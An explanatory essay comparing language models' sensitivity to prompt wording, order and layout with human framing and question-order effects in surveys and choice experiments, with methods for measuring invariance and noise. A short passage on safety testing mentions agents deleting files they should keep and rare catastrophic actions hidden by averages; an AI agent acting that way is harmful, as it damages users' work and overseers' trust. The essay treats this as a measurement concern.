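# Should a model's answers depend on how a question is formatted? People and language models compared

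## What it means for an answer not to depend on how the question is put

Prompt sensitivity, which some researchers call prompt brittleness, is the tendency of a language model to answer differently when someone changes the wording, order or layout of a question without changing what it asks. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and a prompt is all the text it takes in, including the instructions and the question. People who test these models usually consider prompt sensitivity a fault. They reason that the answer should stay the same because the question has, and that a person would hardly notice the difference.

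Here is a small example, adapted from a question that Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, put to models. Today's meeting has moved to tomorrow, 16 October 1924. What is today's date? An evaluator could lay out the possible answers in either of these ways:

| With letters | With numbers, in reverse order |
|---|---|
| A. 14 October 1924 | 1. 17 October 1924 |
| B. 15 October 1924 | 2. 16 October 1924 |
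| C. 16 October 1924 | 3. 15 October 1924 |
| D. 17 October 1924 | 4. 14 October 1924 |

A reliable answerer picks B on the left and 3 on the right, because both stand for 15 October. Someone who picks B and then 2 has chosen the second option both times, but a different date. The evaluator therefore has to convert each label to its date before comparing answers. The table also changes both the labels and the order, so if a model made a mistake on the right-hand list, we couldn't tell which change caused it. Satla and Nagaraj make these changes separately. They either swap the labels while leaving the options in place, or move the options together with their labels.

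The *form* of a question is its wording, order, layout and labels. A change of form is *neutral* if it doesn't change the question's meaning or anything else that bears on the answer. Few would dispute that the change in the table is neutral, but other cases are harder to judge, and researchers have devised tests for them. *Invariance* means giving the same answer, or the same distribution of answers, before and after a change. *Sensitivity* is how much answers vary with the form, beyond how much they vary when the same question is repeated in the same form.

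### Two claims in one premise

The complaint about prompt sensitivity conflates the factual claim that people largely ignore neutral changes in how a question is put with the normative claim that a model should ignore them too.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, write that "meaning-preserving rephrasings should yield meaning-preserving outputs". They mean this for high-stakes work, and accept that summaries and creative writing may vary. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, also treat formatting as something that should not influence how a model interprets a prompt, and neither paper bases its position on how people behave.

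The factual claim has had much less scrutiny. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, describe the idea that only models are brittle as "largely assumed, yet unexplored", and they tested people and models with the same changes. Webson, Loo and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, questioned a related assumption, that people would do badly if their instructions were irrelevant or misleading. In both cases, researchers had been comparing models with assumptions about human behaviour that few had checked.

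Either claim could be true without the other. If people's answers shift when the options are reordered, it doesn't follow that a model marking exams may do the same, just as people's arithmetic mistakes don't excuse a faulty calculator. But a researcher who uses a model to predict survey answers wants it to reproduce whatever sensitivity the respondents have, and a model whose answers never changed with the format would predict theirs less well. Li and colleagues suggest something similar, that brittleness might correctly reflect variation among human annotators. Evidence about people can show whether a model's sensitivity is unusual, but whether it is a fault also depends on what the model is used for.

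### Prompts, templates and chance

Evaluators usually generate prompts from a template, a fixed pattern with gaps that a program fills with each question. Sclar and colleagues break templates into a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a placeholder for the text. If a question lists options, the template also labels them, for example with "(A)" or "[A]". Changing one separator in the template therefore changes every prompt in the test.

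A model's answers also depend partly on chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and sampling draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) gives the probability of token *i* as exp(*yᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*yⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*, where *y* is the model's raw score for a token and *T* is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one comes up 62% of the time at a temperature of 2, 73% at 1 and 88% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%.

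Models that run on a company's servers often vary their answers even at a temperature of zero, which in theory should make them repeat themselves exactly. The software developer Simon Willison relays an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process requests in batches, the size of the batch varies with the load, and the results of the arithmetic vary slightly with the batch. Some models no longer offer the setting. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a user sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

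Lowering the temperature can also exaggerate the effect of format. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of getting a question right with lettered options and a 49% chance with numbered ones. Under ordinary sampling, detecting the difference would take thousands of runs. At a temperature of zero, if a single token decides the answer, the model is always right with letters and always wrong with numbers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly for a related reason. In his example, the chances of a right answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rounding each to 0 or 1 triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

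### Same total, same answers, same distribution

Invariance across two forms of a question can hold at three levels. The *total score* is invariant if the model gets the same number of questions right under both forms. The *single item* is invariant if each question receives the same answer under both. The *distribution* is invariant if each possible answer to a question would come up as often under one form as under the other when the question is asked many times in each.

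A stable total is compatible with a good deal of movement underneath. Take a test of 100 questions on which a model scores 80 with lettered options and 80 with numbered ones:

| | Right with numbers | Wrong with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with letters** | 70 | 10 |
| **Wrong with letters** | 10 | 10 |

The score was 80 out of 100 both times, but ten questions went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. If the ten that were wrong both times kept the same wrong answer, there are 20 *item-level flips*, meaning that the answer changed on 20% of the test. With both scores at 80, anywhere from 0 to 40 questions could move between right and wrong.

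How bad this looks depends on the measure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define prompt robustness as accuracy on reworded prompts divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. The model in the table would score a perfect 1. Faghih and colleagues also look separately at the questions a model first got right and those it first got wrong. Applied to a single change of form, their approach shows that the model lost 12.5% of its right answers (10 of 80) and corrected half of its wrong ones (10 of 20).

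In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) study how irrelevant text placed before a question affects a model's answers. For each question, they compute the change in the model's chance of being right. The plain average of these changes tracks the total score, while the average of their absolute sizes is a measure they call instability. If the model were certain to give each answer in the table, the plain average would be 0 and the instability 0.2. A significance test on the totals would rightly find no difference either, because equal gains and losses are no evidence that the score moved in either direction. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains this for models shrunk to save memory.

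Even when two forms of a question produce the same distribution of answers, individual answers can differ. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly in either form, the form does not affect its accuracy, but if the model answers each form once, one answer will be right and the other wrong 48% of the time. With people, researchers can often observe only the distribution. Someone who has just answered one form of a question will remember it when they see the other, so researchers may give each form to a different group and compare the groups' answers. For this reason, Li and colleagues gave each annotator only one version of a task's instructions.

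Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, also define understanding at this level. They say a model understands what users intend if prompts with the same intent produce the same distribution of responses and prompts with different intents produce different ones. For practical use, they relax this definition so that the distributions for the same intent need only be within a chosen distance of each other, and an evaluator may treat "three" and "3" as one answer.

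Questions with different intents should also get different responses. A model that replied "15 October" to every question would be perfectly invariant and useless. Failing to change an answer when the question's meaning changes is *over-invariance*, and a test that contains only neutral changes cannot detect it. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tests for it by including, alongside paraphrases of medical cases, versions that reverse a value at stake, so that a patient who preferred treatment A now prefers treatment B.

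### The noise floor

The change of form does not explain all 20 flips in the worked example. Suppose the evaluator runs the lettered version a second time, unchanged, and 12 answers flip. Those 12 are the *noise floor*, the variation between runs when the same model gets the identical question. For people, the equivalent is the difference between two samples who both saw the same form. If the numbered version is equally unsteady, changing the form has added 8 flips per 100 questions, and a report of "20% of answers depend on the labels and their order" would be wrong.

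Answers to one version may change more often on a rerun than answers to the other. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, a study of models that judge other models' answers, Yorke (2026) therefore reruns every version and subtracts the average of the two floors. If rerunning the numbered version changed only 6 answers, the average floor would be 9 and the excess 11. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) applies the same idea, under the name "excess answer churn", to question-answering systems that search a collection of documents.

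Let *p* be the chance that the model gets a particular question right with letters, and *q* its chance with numbers. Two lettered runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), two numbered runs with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and one run of each with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third gives the expected excess for that question, (*p* − *q*)². The expected excess over all questions is therefore zero only if the form doesn't change the model's chances on any of them. It is also above zero when a form only makes answers steadier, which Yorke counts as part of the effect.

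Because the difference is squared, very different models can produce the same excess. One model might always answer 8 questions correctly in one form and incorrectly in the other, and have a 50% chance of answering another 24 correctly in either form. Another might have a 25% chance of answering each of 32 questions correctly in one form and a 75% chance in the other. Both would show, on average, 20 flips between forms and 12 on a rerun. So the evaluator can say that the form produced an excess of 8 flips, but not which 8 of the 20 those were, or whether the form affected only 8 questions. To find out, the evaluator would have to ask each question many times in each form.

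A hundred questions is also rather few. If the two counts were independent, the gap between 20 and 12 would have a standard error of about 5, so a gap of 8 could easily be due to chance. At the same rates, 1,000 questions would give a gap of 80 with a standard error of about 16, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also helps to ask each question several times. Miller treats the score on a question as a stable mean plus a random part, and averaging *K* answers divides the variance of the random part by *K*.

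Averaging does not bring the floor to zero, however. Leftover noise always raises a measure based on absolute changes, such as Zhang and colleagues' instability, because chance gains and losses don't cancel. They estimate this increase by drawing both the "before" and "after" answers from runs of the unchanged question and measuring the instability between them, which they then subtract.

### Where single answers count

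Model rankings depend on total scores, which format can still distort. Suppose one model scores 80 with letters and 76 with numbers, while a rival scores 78 with both. The choice of template then decides which model ranks higher. For this reason, Sclar and colleagues argue that comparing models on one arbitrary format confuses a model's quality with how well the format suits it.

Safety tests often depend on a single answer or action, such as whether a model refuses a dangerous request or whether an agent (a model that acts through software tools) deletes a file it should have kept. An extra refusal on one prompt does not undo a harmful answer on another. Zhang and colleagues point out that a change at one step can cause an irreversible action or affect a chain of later decisions. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would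 hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

Users, too, mostly see one answer at a time, and they do not write in templates. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that they paraphrase, reorder their requirements and correct themselves halfway through. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two customers, one who types "cancel my subscription" and one who types "end my plan". If the agent handles only the first request properly, the second customer goes on paying, however good its average performance is. The remedy depends on the noise floor, which is how much the agent's results vary when the wording stays the same. If the agent fails just as often when the first customer's exact words are repeated, the problem is inconsistency, and teaching the agent more synonyms will not fix it.

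## The argument that the same question deserves the same answer, and its limits

The claim that an answer should not depend on how a question is worded is older than language models. It belongs to the theory of rational choice, which describes what a consistent person would choose. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call it the principle of invariance, meaning that people should have the same preference however a choice is described. They add that theorists took the principle so much for granted that they built it into their descriptions of options and did not list it as an axiom.

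The economist Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, uses the logicians' term *extensionality* for the same idea. His example is a consumer whose income and all prices double at the same time. She can buy 50 apples with $100 when they are $2 each, and still 50 with $200 when they are $4 each. Although the figures differ, she can afford the same baskets of goods, so economists assume that she will buy the same things.

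Let *O*(*d*) be the set of options that a description *d* refers to, each with its possible outcomes and their probabilities, and let *c*(*d*) be the option that a person chooses after reading *d*. Invariance requires that, for any two descriptions *d* and *d′*,

if *O*(*d*) = *O*(*d′*), then *c*(*d*) = *c*(*d′*).

The rule requires choosing the same option each time, even if its label changes. It doesn't specify which option to choose, so a person who always picked the worst one would satisfy it. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, point out that this is why such rules are useful to researchers, who seldom know what is best for the people they study but can check whether those people are consistent.

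### The disease problem

The best-known violation is in a paper by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that an unusual disease would kill 600 people in the United States unless the government adopted one of two programmes. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths:

| | Lives saved (152 people) | Deaths (155 people) |
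|---|---|---|
| **Certain programme** | 200 people saved. *72% chose this* | 400 people die. *22% chose this* |
| **Risky programme** | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is. *28% chose this* | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do. *78% chose this* |

If 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die, so each row describes the same programme in two ways. The gap of 50 percentage points is about ten times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently after reading the other version.

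Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life or dollar matters less to them than the one before. The square root is a simple function with this property. The wording changes the reference point, which is 600 deaths when the outcomes are described as lives saved and no deaths when they are described as lives lost. In terms of gains, saving 200 lives for certain is worth √200, or about 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth √600/3, or about 8.2, so the certain programme has the higher value. In terms of losses, 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is worth about −16.3, so the risky programme has the higher value. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this sketch leaves out.

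Experts also seem to be swayed by wording. Arrow reports a study in which physicians compared surgery with radiation for treating cancer. When the figures gave patients' chances of surviving, 84% of the physicians preferred surgery, but only 50% did when the figures gave the chances of dying.

However, the disease problem doesn't show that anyone chose badly. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who cared only about that average could choose based on the wording and do no worse.

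### What inconsistency can cost

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments does show a loss. They asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then make both:

| First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|
| A. Gain $240 for certain. *84% chose this* | C. Lose $750 for certain. *13% chose this* |
| B. 25% chance of gaining $1,000, otherwise nothing. *16% chose this* | D. 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing. *87% chose this* |

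Most people played safe with gains and took a risk with losses, as in the disease problem, so 73% chose both A and D, and only 3% chose both B and C.

The popular pair, A and D, is worse than B and C. Someone who picks A and D receives $240 and has a 75% chance of losing $1,000, so they end up either $240 ahead (25%) or $760 behind (75%). Someone who picks B and C pays $750 and has a 25% chance of winning $1,000, so they end up either $250 ahead (25%) or $750 behind (75%). The odds are the same, but B and C leave the person $10 better off in either case, so decision theorists say that B and C *dominate* A and D. When Tversky and Kahneman showed these totals to another 86 people, all of them chose B and C.

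Real money made little difference. A new group of 126 people faced the same decisions with amounts a fiftieth of the size, and one in ten of them played for real money. Of the 126, 60% chose the dominated pair and 6% chose the better pair.

The gambles make a stronger case for consistency than the disease problem, because nobody who wants money has a reason to be $10 worse off at the same odds. McKenzie and colleagues defend most framing effects, but they accept that two choices that are harmless separately can combine into such an error. They doubt that such finely tuned pairs often occur outside the laboratory. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that such pairs do, for instance among investors, who can't easily add up a whole portfolio without a computer. Neither paper gives figures on how often this happens.

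### Equivalences that people miss

If the rule covered every logical equivalence, it would demand too much, because a person would have to be perfect at mathematics to follow it. Someone offered either $400 or 17 envelopes containing $24 each might take the $400 and lose $8. That is a multiplication mistake, and it doesn't show anything odd about the person's preferences.

Tversky and Kahneman therefore limit the rule to descriptions that a person would, "on reflection", recognise as the same problem. They say that these should lead to the same choice even if the person does not reflect. Under this version, people are at fault for missing an equivalence only if they could have found it with a little thought.

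People often miss equivalences of the second sort. In one experiment, 88 people chose between two lotteries that paid out according to the colour of a marble:

| | White (90%) | Red (6%) | Green (1%) | Blue (1%) | Yellow (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worse lottery** | $0 | +$45 | +$30 | −$15 | −$15 |
| **Better lottery** | $0 | +$45 | +$45 | −$10 | −$15 |

The better lottery pays at least as much for every colour, and everyone chose it. For another 124 people, Tversky and Kahneman merged the colours with the same payout in each lottery. The worse lottery now offered a 6% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of winning $30 and a 3% chance of losing $15. The better one offered a 7% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of losing $10 and a 2% chance of losing $15. Each payout was as likely as before, but the worse lottery now listed two wins and one loss, while the better one listed one win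 and two losses. This time 58% chose the worse lottery, even though one in ten participants would play for real money.

Tversky and Kahneman conclude that people generally obey the axioms of rational choice when it is transparent how the axioms apply, and often break them when it isn't. It is also sensible to blame people for inconsistency only when they can easily see that two descriptions match. If they have to calculate to see it, the effort may be a greater burden than the mistake, and Tversky and Kahneman had already allowed in 1981 that this can justify acting on the most readily available description. That justification doesn't apply when an evaluator replaces "A" with "1" in front of an answer, because seeing that the two versions match takes no calculation.

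People would satisfy invariance if they converted every description into one standard form before choosing. Tversky and Kahneman say that listeners do something like this with ordinary sentences, quickly forgetting whether a speaker used the active or the passive voice, but that people don't do it automatically with choices. Changing the separator or labels in a prompt seems closer to switching from active to passive voice than to describing a lottery differently, which is a reason to expect people to ignore it. But only experiments can show whether they do, and pollsters have long known that small changes in wording can shift survey results.

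The phrase "on reflection" also leaves respondents to judge what counts as the same problem. Kahneman later said so explicitly. He and Tversky reported, without giving figures, that people who saw their own conflicting answers to the disease problem wished to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Frisch, who asked people who had switched between the two versions whether the two should be treated the same. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in another 47% did.

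McKenzie and colleagues then ran their own experiment with a slightly modified disease problem. Participants rated, from −3 to 3, how reasonable it was to answer the two versions differently. Those who had done so gave an average rating of 1.3, and the rest averaged 0.1. Reading arguments for and against invariance hardly changed the ratings. Many people who break the rule are therefore not embarrassed about it, and in some cases they may have a good reason for breaking it.

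### What a choice of words gives away

Two members of that group had proposed such a reason much earlier. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, meaning descriptions where neither can be true without the other, because speakers choose their words for reasons. They call descriptions *information equivalent* if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker used. They argue that a difference in people's choices counts against their rationality only if the descriptions are information equivalent, and that logical equivalence is not enough.

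Suppose a glass is filled to the halfway mark, and a listener wants to know whether it was full or empty beforehand. The numbers here are invented. Before anyone speaks, the two histories are equally likely. Speakers call the glass "half empty" 60% of the time if it used to be full, but only 10% of the time if it used to be empty, and otherwise they call it "half full". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the glass used to be full is:

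- after "half empty", (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 86%
- after "half full", (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 31%

"Half full" and "half empty" are true of the same glasses, yet a listener who treated the phrases alike would be ignoring evidence. Sher and McKenzie show in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that if some background fact makes a speaker more likely to choose a phrase, then hearing that phrase makes the fact more probable. They also explain why researchers overlooked this. Anything that follows from the glass being half full also follows from its being half empty, but the listener also knows which phrase the speaker chose, and choosing one is not equivalent to choosing the other.

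Speakers and listeners do behave roughly this way. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, people rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the outcome. When each colour had come up three times, 83% reported the number of blacks if black was the rarer colour on the die, but only 36% did if black was the more common one. In another experiment, people poured water from a full cup into an empty one and then placed one of the cups on the table. They chose the cup that had started full more often when asked for "a half-empty cup" than when asked for "a half-full cup".

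The same reasoning applies to medical treatments. If doctors tend to quote the death rate when a treatment kills more patients than usual, a patient who hears "15% die" has some reason to think worse of the treatment than one who hears "85% survive".

McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment testing whether such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. One group rated a basketball player as more valuable if they read that he had made 40% of his shots than if they read that he had missed 60%. A second group estimated how well a typical player shoots, and their estimates were lower after reading the "made" version. Everyone in a third group read both figures for the player, together with an estimate from someone in the second group. They rated him more highly if that estimate came from someone who had read the "made" version. In a further experiment, people who knew a lot about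 basketball showed a much smaller framing effect, presumably because they already knew how well a typical player shoots.

This is good evidence for descriptions of a single quantity, such as a survival rate or a shooting record. The disease problem is harder to explain in this way, and Sher and McKenzie write that they do not know whether leaked information matters there. In a preliminary experiment, people said which programme they preferred and then described both to a committee. 81% of those who preferred the certain programme described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the risky one. But the original problem describes both programmes in the same terms, so leaked information would explain the result only if describing both in terms of lives saved somehow made the certain one seem better.

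### Different options, or divided values

Others have argued that the two versions of the disease problem do not describe the same options. As McKenzie and colleagues recount, Mandel proposed in 2014 that people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "*at least* 200 people will be saved". If they read "400 people will die" in the same way, the certain programme saves 200 or more in the first version and 200 or fewer in the second. People could then sensibly choose it in the first version and reject it in the second.

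Kühberger found in 1995 that the framing effect disappeared when he spelled out the certain programme in full, for example as 200 people saved and 400 not saved. This fits Mandel's reading, because the longer description rules out interpreting "200 saved" as "at least 200 saved". But it also fits prospect theory, because the longer description mentions both a gain and a loss.

McKenzie and colleagues reply that the "at least" reading is implausible for gambles with money, where people show the same pattern. Tversky and Kahneman, for example, told 126 people to imagine being $300 richer and offered them either a certain gain of $100 or an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Of these, 72% took the certain gain. They told another 128 people to imagine being $500 richer and offered them either a certain loss of $100 or an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Only 36% took the certain loss.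 Both groups faced the same choice between a certain $400 and an even chance of $300 or $500. Hardly anyone would take "a sure gain of $100" to mean "at least $100", so Mandel's reading can't explain the whole pattern, though it could account for part of the shift in the disease problem.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects in people whose values conflict, even when they fully understand that both descriptions of a choice are accurate. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate such a conflict with an essay by Sartre in which a student must either leave to fight the Nazis or stay to support his mother. Leaving seems right when described as doing his duty to his country and wrong when described as deserting his mother. Bermúdez argues that a rational person should be able to consider the problem under each description in turn. If the conflict remains, a preference that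 shifts with the description may reflect this flexibility rather than a mistake.

People's values can also be vague. Someone may think a hat is worth between $10 and $20, without an exact price in mind. At $15 they prefer neither the hat nor the money, and lowering the price to $14 would not change that. McKenzie and colleagues argue that if the wording of an advertisement sways them, they have made no error, because neither choice was better by their own standards.

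McKenzie and colleagues are sympathetic to Bermúdez, but they note that the theory of choice under unresolved conflict is far from settled and that each framing effect would need its own defence. Bermúdez does not explain simple cases like the disease problem this way. The paired gambles are another limit, since people with vague or divided values can still end up with less money at the same odds.

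These defences also help little when a question has a correct answer. In the example of the rescheduled meeting, today is 15 October regardless of anyone's values, and a person who gives two different dates is wrong at least once. The defences matter more when researchers ask a model for an opinion or for advice on a dilemma. If its answer then changes with the wording, that may be because neither answer is clearly better.

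### When the form is evidence

The objections leave a narrower rule than the one Arrow, Tversky and Kahneman started from. An answer may reasonably depend on a question's form if the form is evidence about what the speaker is asking or about something else relevant to the answer. If the form provides no such evidence, and it is easy to see that the question is the same, the answer should be the same too.

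The wording of a prompt is often evidence about who is asking. A question about gravity in a young child's spelling probably comes from a young child, who needs a simpler explanation than a physics student would. Instructions can also change the task. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave models the same claims and documents with different instructions, including one to concentrate on evidence against the claim. A model that selects different evidence in response is doing what the user wants.

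A template that an evaluator picked at random doesn't provide this kind of evidence. If speakers in the glass example chose between the two phrases by tossing a coin, each phrase would be equally likely whatever the glass's history, so the listener's estimate should stay at 50%. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that this also applies to framing experiments, because researchers assign the descriptions at random.

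But the listener may not know about the coin. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the speaker tossed one and that the speaker chose the words in the usual way. For her, the chance of hearing "half empty" is then 55% if the glass used to be full and 30% if it used to be empty, so hearing it should raise her estimate that the glass used to be full from 50% to 65%. Her reasoning is sound even if the speaker did toss a coin and the phrase gives no evidence. A language model is in a similar position. Its training text comes largely from writers who chose their wording and layout for reasons, and nothing in an ordinary prompt indicates that a program picked the template at random. Some formats may even suggest that the prompt comes from a test.

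But uncertainty about where the format came from can excuse only some changes in an answer. Suppose an answerer is 95% sure that today is 15 October, or odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also that evaluators are 1.2 times as likely to use numbered options when the obvious answer is wrong as when it is right. Seeing numbered options should then lower the odds to about 16 to 1, or 94%, and the answerer should still pick 15 October. If only two dates were plausible, evidence this weak could justify a switch only if the answerer's first choice had started with less than a 55% chance of being right.

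## Experiments on people: how far answers depend on wording, order and layout

Most of the evidence on people comes from *split-ballot* experiments, in which a polling organisation puts one form of a question to a random half of its sample and another form to the other half. Because the split is random, the halves should hold much the same views, so if their answers differ by more than sampling error, the form of the question is responsible. Researchers have run thousands of these experiments since the 1940s and found differences ranging from none to more than 30 percentage points.

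### "Forbid" and "not allow"

In one of the best-known experiments, in 1941, Donald Rugg asked half of his American respondents whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, reports that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, give 62% and 46% for the same experiment. Both pairs can be right if about one person in six had no opinion and the higher figures exclude those people.

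Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious, according to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*. Frankovic, who ran surveys for CBS News, adds that "allow" can suggest approval, and that people without a firm view may say no to both questions. Pollsters count "no, don't allow" as opposition to the speeches and "no, don't forbid" as tolerance of them, so someone who says no to both appears to hold opposite views. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asks whether the verbs change people's opinions or only the answers they pick to express them. If only the answers change, people have the same view of the speeches under both wordings, but "yes" and "no" have different meanings.

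The effect appears reliably with Rugg's question but varies widely with others. Klein and colleagues repeated thirteen psychological experiments, including Rugg's, with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and the gap between "forbid" and "not allow" appeared in all 36. In 1989 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, used the two verbs in questions on other subjects. When asked about marriage between black and white people, 32% would not allow it and 19% would forbid it. For a speech by an admitted communist, the figures were 35% and 34%. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) pools all the research on these verbs since 1940 and finds a large average effect with huge variation around it. Some of the variation is related to how complex the issue is, which suggests that people with weaker attitudes are more influenced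 by the verb.

People also lean towards agreeing. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe an experiment with two opposite statements about crime. When the statement was that individuals are more to blame than social conditions, 59.6% agreed. When it was that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, only 43.2% disagreed. People who blame both equally can't explain the gap, because they should disagree with both statements, which would make the second figure higher. The General Social Survey tested the effect of agree-or-disagree wording on a question about women in politics in 1974 and again in 1982, and *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports much the same result both times.

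Adding a couple of words can have a smaller effect. In 1974, 65.8% of Americans said that an opponent of religion should be "allowed to speak" in their community, and 71.7% said that he should be "allowed the freedom to speak". Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries. They found that the extra words raised support only in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, where freedom is an especially prominent value. People there seem to have responded to the reminder of a principle they cared about, which is sensible even though the proposal was the same.

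### Gains and losses again

The disease problem, in which people choose between programmes described in lives saved or in deaths, has also been replicated. Klein and colleagues gave it to all 36 samples, naming the local country instead of the United States, and it was one of ten effects, out of the thirteen they tested, that replicated consistently. Whether people took part in a laboratory or online, and in the United States or abroad, generally made little difference to any of the effects.

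*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, 2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral questions, with 49,564 participants, in which researchers described the same act or outcome in positive or negative terms. Where separate groups saw each description, the average effect was *d* = 0.50, meaning that the groups' average judgements differed by half of the standard deviation within a group. If judgements follow a bell curve and people approve of an act when their judgement passes a fixed point, an effect of this size could raise approval from 40% to 60%. By the same conversion, the field's most famous example, the original disease result of 72% against 22%, has an effect of about 1.4, which is far larger than typical.

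Even 0.50 is probably too high. McDonald found signs of publication bias, which occurs when journals tend to print striking results and researchers tend to leave the rest unpublished. Correcting for it lowers the estimate.

The effect also depends on what a description leaves out. In the disease problem, deleting the risky programme's zero outcome ("2/3 chance that nobody is saved", or "1/3 chance that nobody dies") can eliminate the effect, while deleting the other outcome makes it larger. This is hard for prospect theory to explain, because an outcome worth zero adds nothing to the value of the gamble, so deleting it should change nothing.

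### The question that came before

People can answer the same question differently depending on which question came before it. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. People found it harder to refuse communist reporters after saying that American reporters should be admitted.

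A repeat in 1980 found a gap considerably smaller than the original 36 points. When Klein and colleagues tried the question with North Korea or another suitable country as the rival, the effect was significant in only 36% of their samples, as Silber and colleagues report. But an average sample had only about 176 people, or 88 for each order, and the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be significant in a group that small. Combining the samples gave a clear effect in the expected direction, and the differences between samples were no bigger than chance would produce.

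Stark and colleagues tested another classic effect on probability samples in twelve countries. Their question was whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. Half of the respondents answered it first, and half answered it after a question about abortion when the baby is likely to have a serious defect. These are some of the results, with the American experiment from 1979 for comparison:

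| Sample | People | In favour, asked first | In favour, asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1979 | 293 | 60.7% | 48.1% |
| United States, Gallup | 1,963 | 65.0% | 54.8% |
| Germany, GESIS | 4,188 | 77.7% | 56.9% |
| Sweden | 1,718 | 93.4% | 90.0% |
| Japan | 1,471 | 41.2% | 42.9% |

The difference in the Japanese sample is within sampling error, and so is a drop of 5.5 points in a second American sample. Answers to the question about a defect hardly changed with question order.

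Researchers have disagreed about why the order matters. One possible explanation is that respondents assume nobody asks the same thing twice, so they take the later question to be about women whose babies are healthy. They would then be answering a narrower question, and their answers should differ. Another is that wanting no more children may look like a weaker reason beside a serious defect, as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. When researchers asked people to explain their answers, none mentioned birth defects, which counts against the first explanation. Both explanations require people to see a defect as a much stronger reason than wanting no more children. Stark and colleagues found the effect in Denmark and Norway, where people did not see it that way, so neither explanation covers every case.

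### The order of the options

The order of possible answers has a smaller average effect, though on a long list it can be large. In the 1984 General Social Survey, interviewers handed people a card listing thirteen qualities and asked for the three most desirable in a child. Two-thirds of the sample saw the usual order and one-third saw it reversed. Among the 1,351 people with complete answers, the choices included:

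| Quality | Usual position | Chose it, usual order | Chose it, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1st | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Honest | 3rd | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Sound judgement | 5th | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Considerate of others | 11th | 24.9% | 39.5% |

Good manners fell from fifth to eleventh in popularity when it moved from the top of the card to the bottom. Honesty lost 17 points but still came first. The people who saw the usual order had more schooling, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large. When the interviewers then asked for the three least important qualities, the order hardly affected the answers.

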